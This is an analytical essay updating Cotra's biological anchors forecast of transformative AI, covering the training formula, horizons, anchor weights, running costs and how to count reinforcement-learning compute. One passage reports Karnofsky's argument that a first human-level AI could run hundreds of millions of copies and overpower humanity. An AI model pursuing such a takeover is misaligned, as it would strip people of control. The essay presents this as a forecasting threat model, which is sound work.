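# Counting reinforcement-learning and inference compute in the biological anchors forecast

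## What the biological anchors report estimates and how AI training has changed since

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, written at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. TAI means AI that makes the world economy grow at roughly 30% a year instead of the current 3%. Specifically, the report estimates the year in which somebody could afford the computation to train one model that, running as many copies, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows how much computation that takes, so Cotra based a wide range of guesses on biological "anchors", such as the processing power of a human brain. Her median estimate was 2052. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a visual summary in 2022 and thought the report had probably strongly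 shaped the views of many AI safety researchers.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition. It measures an amount of work, not speed. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction to the subject, compares it to a distance, which takes more or less time to travel depending on the vehicle. Because the amounts are so large, this report writes them as powers of ten, so 1e16 is a one followed by sixteen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

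The models discussed here are neural networks, whose parameters are adjustable numbers set by training. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt (called a rollout), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Running the model after training is called inference. A reasoning model has learned, mostly through RL, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses far more compute for inference on a hard question than a model that answers immediately.

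### How the forecast fits together

Cotra's forecast has four components. Most of the report is about the 2020 training requirement, which is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The other three are trends in algorithmic progress, the price of compute, and the willingness to spend on a single training run.

The phrase "with the methods of 2020" is needed because the capability a given number of FLOP produces depends on the algorithms used. Cotra's main evidence for this was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers and found that the best design of 2019 could match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 classifier, with about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had needed. Cotra fixes the year at 2020 and allows researchers two to five years to work out a design. To place a later training run on her scale, one multiplies its physical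 FLOP by the gain in efficiency since 2020. If methods have become ten times as efficient, a run of 1e27 FLOP counts as 1e28 in 2020-algorithm terms.

The image-classifier study implied that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task that nobody has yet performed. She admitted to having done "very little research" on this component, and her rate turned out to be much too slow. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. In her forecast, spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

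To get a probability for a given year, Cotra multiplies the dollars somebody would spend on a training run by the FLOP each dollar buys, which gives the size of the largest affordable run. She represents the FLOP needed to train a transformative model as a probability distribution, which shifts downwards as algorithms improve. The share of that distribution at or below the largest affordable run is the probability that somebody could afford to train a transformative model by that year.

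### The training formula

For most of her anchors Cotra computes the requirement from one expression:

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of model activity that corresponds to one second of human thought or reading. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, however fast the hardware runs. H is the effective horizon, which is how long, in subjective seconds, the model has to act before feedback shows whether it did well. Each such stretch counts as one data point, so a data point takes F × H FLOP. P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that Cotra fitted to earlier training results, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters.

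Cotra bases her median for F on the brain, which she puts at about 1e15 FLOP per second. She adds an order of magnitude because she expects the designs of 2020 to be somewhat worse than evolution's, so F is 1e16. She estimates P from existing networks, which perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. A model working at human speed would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second, which gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She settles on 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. With K at about 1700 and α at 0.8, P^α is 3.8e11, the model needs about 6.5e14 data points, and the training run comes to 6.5e30 × H.

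One can test these constants on an example in the report itself, a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. Cotra gives it 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. The formula returns 2.3e25 FLOP, which agrees with her 2e25, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. (The line as printed has 1e11 where the parameter count should go, which would give nearly 4e26; her answer fits the smaller number.)

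The figure of 6.5e30 × H differs from those in summaries of the report. One summary that circulated soon after publication uses 1e13 data points and gets H × 1e29, though it notes that Cotra's own distributions centre on H × 1e30. F is 1e16 in every version, so the difference comes entirely from the number of data points, and 6.5e14 is 65 times the summary's round figure. A reader commenting on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) cites another median, 22 trillion (2.2e13).

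The medians in the report fall in between. Dividing Cotra's median requirement for short, medium and long horizons by the median horizon in each case gives about 3e29, 1e30 and 3e30. Some of the spread is rounding. The rest probably arises because she multiplies whole distributions, with K and α uncertain as well as F and P, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the medians. The result is especially sensitive to the exponent α. With P at 3e14, lowering α from 0.80 to 0.74 reduces the estimate from 6.5e30 to about 1e30. For an update, H × 1e30 is the sensible working figure, uncertain by at least half an order of magnitude in either direction.

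The report's exponent for how training data scales with model size is also out of date. Cotra took her figure of 0.8 largely from a 2020 study of language models. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, and Cotra took this to mean that a transformative model needs more data than she had thought. She fixes the model's size from the brain and then asks how much data suits a model of that size, so a steeper data law raises her estimate of the compute required and can push the forecast date back, even though the discovery makes training more efficient. One reader objected that the older recipe still works, so finding a better one can only bring TAI closer. That is right for anyone aiming at a given level of performance rather than a given model size.

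### The effective horizon

Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

The argument for a long horizon is that developers might have to train models for the ability to learn. In 2020, Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. The standard training algorithm is far less efficient. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text and was still less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. Evolution selected for the ability to learn over generations lasting months or years, and it may take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

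However, Cotra lists several ways developers might get by with less. Human graders can reward steps that tend to lead to good outcomes, without waiting for the outcomes. Long-horizon skills may be simple once a model has learned short-horizon ones. OpenAI's Dota bot played matches of about 20 minutes but trained with a horizon of about two minutes, and it beat people mainly on fast tactical play. Developers might also train a model on short steps of explicit reasoning, string many steps together to reach a hard decision, and then train the model to imitate the result. The field moved toward roughly this method four years later.

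Estimating how these considerations average out is close to guesswork. In one toy version, Cotra supposes that a fraction q of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32-year skills. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, and training at the longer horizon takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

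### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra splits the neural network estimate into three bands of horizon length, each spanning a factor of 1,000, and adds three other anchors. She weights each of the six by her probability that the true compute requirement looks the way that anchor predicts.

| Anchor | Where the figure comes from | Median, in 2020-algorithm FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32, about 1e24 FLOP, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
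| Short-horizon neural network | The formula, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, but with 7.5e8 parameters, one per byte of the human genome, and H from 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The formula, H from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The formula, H from 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brain activity since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
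| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | no figure | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary gives 15% weight to short horizons and 20% to long ones, but Cotra's text has these reversed. Her weights match her total of about 35% for the three anchors that require the least compute (5 + 20 + 10), whereas 15% on short horizons would make it 30%. The summary also gives medians of 1e32 and 1e37 for the short and long bands, where Cotra gives 1e31 and 1e38. The summary is more reliable on where the long band starts. Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours, which fits neither the band's stated median of one year nor her rule that the bands have equal width, while the summary gives 1e6 seconds (about 1.7 weeks), which fits both.

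The evolution and lifetime anchors, at the two extremes, don't use the formula. For evolution, Cotra multiplies 1e16 seconds of animal history by 1e25 FLOP per second, the combined computation of about 1e21 ancestors with nervous systems no bigger than a nematode worm's. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplies the brain's 1e15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, then adds three orders of magnitude, partly because machine learning already uses far more data than any child sees. The result is 1e27 FLOP, which rises to 1e28 after a correction she applies to every anchor. If a run the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system of 2019, were enough for TAI, some company would surely have noticed. She therefore rules out anything below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and reduces the probability of values from there to 1e27, with smaller reductions for higher values. The lifetime anchor loses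 about 30% of its probability and the short-horizon anchor about 10%.

The spread from 1e28 to 1e41 largely reflects ignorance, but it affects the median less than one might expect. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the high and low anchors roughly cancel. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the median forecast. The spread matters more for the early years, because only the low anchors allow transformative AI that soon.

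### From the anchors to a date

Cotra's starting point for 2025 is 4e17 FLOP per dollar and a $1 billion training run, which gives 4e26 FLOP. By 2035, four halvings of the price of compute have multiplied this by 16 and five doublings of spending by 32, for a run of about 2e29 FLOP. If algorithms have halved the compute requirement every 2.5 years since 2020, that run is equivalent to 64 times as many FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or 1.3e31, which is the short-horizon anchor's median. The run is therefore large enough to cover about half of that anchor's 20% weight, most of the lifetime anchor's 5%, and the lower tails of the genome and medium-horizon anchors. The total is close to the 15% probability that Cotra then gave to TAI by 2036.

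The calculation gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 that somebody could afford the final training run, with the median in 2052. TAI itself could come later if a project lacked the data or training environments or if regulation delayed it, and sooner if somebody found a cheaper route than one giant model. Cotra guessed that these factors roughly cancel around mid-century and rounded her median for TAI to 2050. She thought 2040 was the most aggressive median one could plausibly defend and 2080 the most conservative.

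Within two years Cotra had moved to the aggressive end of her earlier range. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave a median of about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model need only automate most AI research, since the resulting speed-up would soon produce the remaining capabilities. Such a model could be smaller and would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which removed the main argument for long horizons. She also found that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as many FLOP as she had estimated.

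In a later online exchange, Cotra put her 25th percentile at about 2028 and her median at 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model gives about a 5% chance of TAI by the first date and 9 to 11% by the second, so her probabilities had risen roughly fivefold. This slightly overstates the change, because the later forecast was for a weaker milestone than TAI.

Cotra's 2026 forecasts are about the automation of AI research. In January, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost completely take over AI research and development by the end of the year, and a 2.5% chance of AI that could sustain itself without people. She also predicted how AI would do on the software tasks of METR, the evaluation organisation where she now works. METR rates a model by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds about half the time. This measures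 what a finished model can do and has no direct connection with the effective horizon H, which concerns how a model learns. Her median forecast for the time horizon in December was 24 hours. By February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66), and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100. She kept the 10% estimate but called full automation of AI research much more likely over the following three to five years. Her argument relies on benchmark results and does not use the anchors.

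### What changed after 2024

Since late 2024 a growing share of frontier compute has gone into RL and into letting models reason at length. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) inferred that it probably did not rest on a much better pretrained model, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weaker returns in further pretraining than in RL. Astral Codex Ten dates a change in the growth rate of METR's time horizons to the same shift, around 2024, but doubts that it affected the forecast much, arguing that Cotra was not measuring that parameter and that the effect is probably too small to show on a scale of a dozen orders of magnitude. That may be right, but checking it requires a calculation, and the first difficulty is deciding what to count. The formula has a single total for training, while a developer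 now spends compute on pretraining, rollouts and long chains of reasoning in everyday use, and it is not obvious which of these belong in 2020-algorithm FLOP. The second is determining whether a trained model is still cheap to run, since Cotra's test of affordability covers the training run and treats the cost of running the copies as minor.

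## Where the report assumes that a trained model is cheap to run

Cotra's report does not forecast running costs, the price of having a trained model do a given piece of work. Readers have to infer her assumptions about them from her description of a transformative model, her estimate of how much computation it performs, and her test of when somebody can afford it.

### What the report takes for granted

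In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra said that her starting point was a "virtual human", a model that can do what a person working remotely does, about as well and "about as cheaply and quickly". She thought that such a model would be enough to transform the economy if it existed today. Her target therefore includes low cost, which matters because the forecast concerns one trained model working as a great many copies, and a model that did every job at a thousand times the usual salary would add little to growth.

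The amount of computation is F in the training formula, which Cotra sets at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. She explained to Filan that the underlying brain estimate is based on each synapse firing about once a second and performing one to ten FLOP each time. She adds a net order of magnitude to that estimate, going up a couple of orders because human designs tend to be worse than evolution's and down one because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does.

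Cotra gives three reasons for her range of 0.1 to 10 inputs a second for a model running at human speed, with each input taking one forward pass through the network. Synapses fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4. Human reaction times are around 250 milliseconds, or 100 milliseconds for fighter pilots and the best video game players, which would require 4 to 10 passes a second. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, her range works out to between 1e15 and 1e17 FLOP per pass.

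Developers can run a model much faster than this, and Cotra expects that training on very long tasks would require thousands of passes a second. Running a model faster doesn't change the compute used per subjective second, but a model that needed more subjective time than a person would use more compute to do the same work. The report has no term for this extra time, so if a model has to write out ten hours' worth of reasoning to do one hour of human work, that hour takes ten times the compute estimated from F.

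Cotra's test of affordability leaves out the cost of running the model. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the forecast date arrives when AI labs can spend as much as training costs. Cotra told Filan that she uses this date as a proxy for the arrival of TAI, and she did not mention the cost of running copies of the model as a reason TAI might come later.

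The spending ceiling of 1% of GDP, which Cotra put at roughly $800 billion, likewise applies to a single training run. She said a fuller version would model firms' incentives, including how much of the profit a developer could capture. That model would need to include running costs, since they determine the profit on each hour of work sold. Open Philanthropy's report on takeoff speeds (how quickly AI goes from hugely useful to human-level) extends Cotra's framework to include the compute needed to run AI. In that report, AI can readily automate a share of tasks only if it is capable enough to do them and there is enough compute to run a copy in place of every person doing them.

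### Why running is cheap compared with training

Cotra's formula gives a good reason to concentrate on training. The training requirement is F multiplied by the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs, so dividing it by F gives the length of time the same computation could run the finished model. With a requirement of 1e30 × H and F at 1e16, that is 1e14 × H seconds. For a horizon of one second, this is about 3 million years of running a single model, or one year of running 3 million copies. The higher requirement of 6.5e30 × H gives about 20 million model-years at the same horizon.

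Training a model on 3 million years of experience in six months takes enough chips to run the equivalent of 6 million copies at once, each at human speed. After training, those chips are still available to run copies of the trained model.

Longer horizons allow many more copies. A horizon of one minute gives about 190 million model-years, and a horizon of one hour gives 11 billion, enough to run more than one copy for every person alive for a year. In this range, it hardly matters if the estimate of the compute needed to run the model is off by a factor of ten.

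In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky uses this inference to argue that AI systems could overpower humanity. He compares training a model to what Microsoft spent developing Windows, and running a model to what it costs one person to use Windows. From the report's estimates, he concludes that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than a thousand times the number of employees at Intel or Google. His figure comes to about 1e16 seconds of running, which corresponds in the formula to a horizon of a minute or two. That horizon is well inside Cotra's short-horizon band, so it is not an extreme case by her standards.

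Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, presents the same idea in his recent essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei was one of the technical advisors whose discussions with Cotra led to her report. He expects that a developer could repurpose the resources used for training to run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A few million instances at those speeds would equal tens or hundreds of millions at human speed, which is not far from Karnofsky's number.

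However, the argument is weakest when training takes the least compute. F appears in both the compute needed to train the model and the compute needed to run it, so it cancels out of their ratio, leaving the amount of experience the model needs. Running a trained model takes little compute relative to training it because the model learns so slowly. The lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP would run one copy of a 1e16 FLOP/s model for only about 32,000 years. In the limiting case, where a model learned as efficiently as a person, the training compute would run one copy for 32 years. So anyone who expects TAI soon because they think training will take little compute can't also assume that there will be hundreds of millions of copies.

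Algorithmic progress can also weaken the conclusion. If the compute needed to run the model stayed at 1e16 FLOP per second while the training requirement fell by a factor of 64, as in the 2035 example, the 3 million model-years would shrink to about 50,000. If running the model became more efficient at the same rate, the ratio wouldn't change. The affordability test gives the same result in both cases, so Cotra didn't need to choose between them.

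### What an hour of work would cost

The ratio compares running a model only with training it. In 2020, a training run of 1e30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion, roughly half of American GDP, and almost anything looks cheap next to that. Whether a copy is cheap compared with a human worker depends on the date. The report gives no hourly price, so the figures below are a new calculation from Cotra's inputs.

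One hour at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second takes 3.6e19 FLOP. Cotra assumes 1e17 FLOP per dollar in her video game example, which she calls optimistic for 2020. At that price an hour costs $360, or about $720,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. Her starting value for 2025 is 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which matches two halvings of the 2020 price. She expects prices to level off eventually, but too late to matter before 2052.

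| Year | Cost of one hour | Largest training budget | Copies the same sum would run for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $90 | $1 billion | 1,300 |
| 2030 | $22 | $5.7 billion | 29,000 |
| 2035 | $5.60 | $32 billion | 650,000 |
| 2040 | $1.40 | $180 billion | 15 million |
| 2052 | 5 cents | about $800 billion | about 2 billion |

The last column assumes that the copies run day and night at human speed, and that running a model uses the hardware as efficiently as training does. It also holds F at 1e16, which somewhat understates the number of copies in the early years. Cotra sets the number of parameters about 30 times lower than F, so a smaller model needs less data as well as less computation per data point, and the training requirement grows roughly as F to the power 1.8. Any transformative model that could be trained in 2030 would probably be smaller than her median. With a horizon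 of one second, the largest run she forecasts for that year would be enough to train a model about a third that size, and the same sum would then pay to run about 85,000 copies.

At Cotra's median date of 2052, the report barely needs to assume that a trained model is cheap to run, because an hour would cost $5 even if she had underestimated F by two orders of magnitude. An error of that size is quite possible. She told Filan that the estimate for the brain alone is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, and that how a transformative model compares with a brain adds more uncertainty. In 2030 the same error would put the price at over $2,000 an hour, and the model would not meet her description of a virtual human. Around 2029, a model with an F of 1e16 becomes competitive with American wages of about $30 an hour.

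The report could safely ignore running costs largely because its central forecast date was so far off. Astral Codex Ten now describes a forecast centred on the 2050s as implausible and puts most current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Over that period, Cotra's inputs give running costs ranging from more than a typical wage to well under a dollar.

Cotra's 2022 correction to the price of compute gives nine times as many FLOP per dollar, which lowers the cost of an hour to $40 in 2020 and $2.50 in 2030. At those prices, a model of her median size is competitive with people almost from the start. The correction doesn't change F or account for models that need more subjective time than people do. The cost of running present models should be measured from their prices and token counts, not read off this table.

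The number of copies also depends on who is paying. In 2035, a second budget of $32 billion would run 650,000 copies, which could do the work of nearly 3 million full-time employees. That is a lot of research, but less than 2% of the American workforce. Each copy would cost $5.60 an hour to run, and at that price customers would presumably pay for many more, until the supply of chips became the limit. The estimate from training costs is therefore a lower bound on the number of copies once an hour of the model's work sells for more than it costs. Before then, the estimate has little economic meaning, because few people would want to run the copies that the developer could afford.

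### Waiting for a "sufficiently expensive model"

Because Cotra fixes in advance how much compute the model uses to run, improvements that let a smaller model do the same work can make her forecast later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022) observed this on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, in a discussion on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a post that links to the Chinchilla paper and shares its title.

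To test their rule for scaling data, the Chinchilla researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters, also called Chinchilla, using the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. It also uses about a quarter as much computation to process each token. A developer would prefer Chinchilla for both reasons, yet it is further than Gopher, by a factor of four, below the 1e16 FLOP per subjective second that Cotra expects of a transformative model.

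In the same thread, the researcher Jacob Hilton worked out how the result affected Cotra's forecast. Suppose a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current models. Under Cotra's exponent of 0.8, it needs 10,000 times as much data. If data grows in direct proportion to parameters, it needs 100,000 times as much, so training takes ten times as much compute as she estimated. Hilton thought this would delay the forecast by a few years, to the extent that one relies on the neural network anchors. That is consistent with Cotra's own trends, which together make up a factor of ten in about two and a half years.

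Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that a more efficient method should shorten timelines, and suggested lowering the estimate of how many parameters TAI needs. nostalgebraist agreed about actual timelines, unless finding enough data became an obstacle, but pointed out that the method would still lengthen the forecast's timelines. The forecast bases its parameter count on a model that uses about as much compute to run as the brain, so it doesn't predict TAI until there is a "sufficiently expensive model", however good models that use less compute become.

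The observation is right about the formula, but Chinchilla probably has little effect on the whole forecast. Cotra already assumes that algorithms improve every year, so a discovery of this kind brings TAI closer only if it exceeds the progress she had built in. Hilton made this point in reply to Kokotajlo and doubted that Chinchilla came close to several years of unexpected progress. nostalgebraist reread the report and found that Cotra's probability distribution for the exponent was broad, with substantial weight on data growing in proportion to parameters or faster. Chinchilla therefore changed her estimate less than the difference between exponents of 0.8 and 1.0 suggests.

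Someone updating the forecast might mistakenly raise the exponent to 1.0 without also including the gain in efficiency. An improvement in training would then only push the forecast date later.

The same thing can happen with mixture-of-experts models, in which each input passes through only a small part of the network. Cotra mentions an early example, Google's GShard, as an exception to her usual ratio of computation to parameters. If each input used a tenth of the parameters, a model running on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have ten times as many parameters, and by her formula it would need about six times as much data and training compute. That would add two years to the forecast. Yet developers choose this design because they get a better model for the same compute.

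Cotra expected researchers to move towards more computation per parameter, because models with fewer parameters need less data. Reasoning models do something similar by using the same parameters many more times before they answer. If the extra passes count towards F, a fairly small model that reasons for long enough could reach 1e16 FLOP per second of human work it replaces, and it would need far less training data than Cotra's 3e14 parameters imply. If they don't count, the model's F stays orders of magnitude below 1e16, however much work the model can do.

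## Adding up the compute spent on reinforcement learning

Inference performed during a training run is training compute, and is separate from compute spent serving users. A model that writes a million attempts at maths problems for its own training does the same kind of work as one answering customers, but its developer needs those attempts to produce the finished model. Cotra's formula already includes this compute, since F × H is the computation a model performs while it acts and waits for feedback, which describes an RL rollout at least as well as text prediction.

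### Where the FLOP go

A language model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token, and in a mixture-of-experts model they are a small part of the total. Training also works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about 4 more FLOP, so pretraining takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

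RL adds steps before the update. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on an early reasoning model. The model generates 16 answers to each question, using 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. For maths and code, a program compares each answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. For tasks such as writing, a second model grades each answer. If the grader is as large as the first model, as DeepSeek's were, this takes another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A frozen earlier copy of the model also processes each answer, using 2 more FLOP per parameter per token, so that training can penalise changes that move the model too far from that copy.

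The procedure compares each answer's score with the average for its group of 16. If two answers are right, the update pushes the model strongly towards each of them and weakly away from each of the 14 wrong ones. The update uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as in pretraining. The whole cycle uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token if it includes only writing the answers and updating the model, 10 with the frozen copy, and 12 with a full-sized grader as well.

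DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 that learned to reason by RL alone, is a good example. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or 5.3 million in total. DeepSeek reports that responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training, so 10,000 tokens per rollout is a generous average. At that length, the rollouts total 53 billion tokens.

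| Step | FLOP per active parameter per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rollouts | 2 | 3.9e21 |
| Reading them with the frozen copy | 2 | 3.9e21 |
| Updating the weights | 6 | 1.2e22 |
| All three | 10 | 2.0e22 |

R1-Zero started from the pretrained base of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining therefore took 3.3e24 FLOP, and RL added about 0.6% to that.

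RL looks much bigger when measured in chip time than in FLOP. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), which is 3.8% of the 2.66 million that pretraining had taken. The measures differ because the model writes one token at a time during RL, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. R1-Zero's chips averaged 5 or 6% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, against about 35% in pretraining. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining, and for RL it assumes 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. Reading a share of GPU-hours or dollars as a share of FLOP therefore overstates RL, in this example by a factor of six.

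### What belongs in the total

The total should include rollouts that the developer discards. In preparing R1, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. For a later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a procedure that ignores low-scoring rollouts if the current version of the model would be unlikely to write them. The compute spent on discarded rollouts counts because the method has to generate failures to find something to learn from. Each takes less compute than a rollout used for training, since the developer generates and perhaps scores it but doesn't update the model on it. Discarded rollouts are hard to count because developers tend to publish the number of samples they trained on, not the number they generated. An outsider who estimates compute from the published number will get too low a figure.

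Grader models should count for the same reason. They matter more now that many graders write out their reasoning before giving a score. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained is also the grader, and DeepSeek uses RL to train it to judge as well as to answer. A count that included only the compute spent on answers would miss the compute spent on judging and on training the model to judge.

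Synthetic data, meaning training data that another model wrote, is harder to count. The compute used to generate it clearly belongs in the total, but the compute used to train the model that wrote it may not. One reason to include that training compute is that Cotra asks how much compute a capability would take with 2020 methods, and nobody in 2020 had a reasoning model to copy. But one model can generate data for many others, and adding its full training compute to each of them counts the same computation repeatedly. For DeepSeek's models, the sum would also be circular, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from the R1 series, while R1 started from V3's pretrained base and learned partly from text that V3 had rewritten.

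A workable rule is to count the compute used to train a teacher model once if the developer built the teacher for this model, and otherwise to count only the compute used to generate the data. DeepSeek-V4 shows why the teacher's training sometimes has to be included. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with RL, then trained a single student on its own attempts, adjusting it towards what the relevant specialist would have written. This replaced the previous version's mixed RL stage. A count that covered only the step that produced the final model would include hardly any RL, even though the model's reasoning came from RL on the specialists.

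Cotra counts only the final training run, not failed runs or experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 22.6% and 12.3% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their spending when they went public. Including all of OpenAI's research compute would multiply the spending by about ten, but the FLOP by less, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Following Cotra keeps the comparison consistent. She fitted her constants to the results of single runs and forecast spending on the largest single run, so an update that added experiments to one side of the comparison would have to add them to the other.

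With RL, however, it is harder to tell what belongs to the final run. R1-Zero generated the first examples of reasoning that R1 learned from, though it might look like an experiment because R1's weights don't descend from its weights. DeepSeek includes R1-Zero in R1's compute, which comes to 147,000 GPU-hours with it and 46,000 without. DeepSeek leaves out its trials on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, and both choices fit the rule.

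Published counts of GPU-hours differ in what they include. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours for a model aimed at Indian languages and leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and side experiments, which matches Cotra's definition. It also leaves out the compute used to run models that translated training data, which should be included. In *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026), a study covering 132 RL runs, an eighth of the GPU-hours went to testing the models during training. A total taken straight from the cluster's records would include that testing by default.

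### Whether environments are still cheap

An RL environment is whatever the model acts on, such as a game, a website or a folder of code with tests. Cotra's formula has no term for the compute used to run it. She argued that text and code take almost no resources to store and serve, that game-playing agents and the games used similar amounts of computation, and that there was no obvious reason for environments to grow faster than models.

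For agents trained on real software tasks, the assumption still holds when compute is measured in FLOP. Suppose a model with 49 billion active parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, processes 50,000 tokens while fixing a bug. At 10 FLOP per parameter per token, the rollout takes 2.5e16 FLOP. If the environment uses eight ordinary processor cores for ten minutes, at a generous 1e11 operations a second each, it adds 5e14 operations, or 2%. The token count should include what the model reads, such as error messages and files, as well as what it writes. If the environment contains another model, such as one simulating a customer, that model's computation is counted the same way as a grader's.

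The assumption is much weaker when measured in money or time. At 10% utilisation, the model's share of that rollout needs about four minutes on one GPU, which costs 14 cents at $2 an hour. The processor cores would cost around 5 cents at typical cloud prices, more than a third as much. Slow tests can also leave GPUs idle. DeepSeek reports that its program for checking answers needed no GPU memory but ran slowly, so its engineers ran the checks alongside other work.

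Developers also have to build or buy the environments. For V3.2, DeepSeek used models to generate more than 1,800 environments with 85,000 tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a smaller research project, used about 3,500 GPU-hours to generate environments and tasks, on top of 61,000 for its experiments. Buying environments can cost far more. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. That is as much as Cotra's whole budget for the largest training run of 2025, although a developer can use the same environments for several models. Money spent on environments barely changes the FLOP count, but it reduces the FLOP a given budget can buy.

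### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek's figures are the most useful because they cover successive models from one company. V3, released in late 2024, used 5,000 GPU-hours for everything after pretraining, or 0.2% of its pretraining GPU-hours. R1 added 147,000, or 5.5%. For V3.2, a year after V3, DeepSeek reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that is also a share of chip time, and utilisation was as low as R1-Zero's, it would be less than 2% of the pretraining FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7e24 FLOP (49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens), three times V3's, but DeepSeek doesn't give a comparable share for RL in its description of the specialist models.

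The Indian-language model is at the low end, with RL taking 763 of about 53,000 recorded GPU-hours, or 1.4%. That share would be even smaller if the total included pretraining the existing model that its developers started from.

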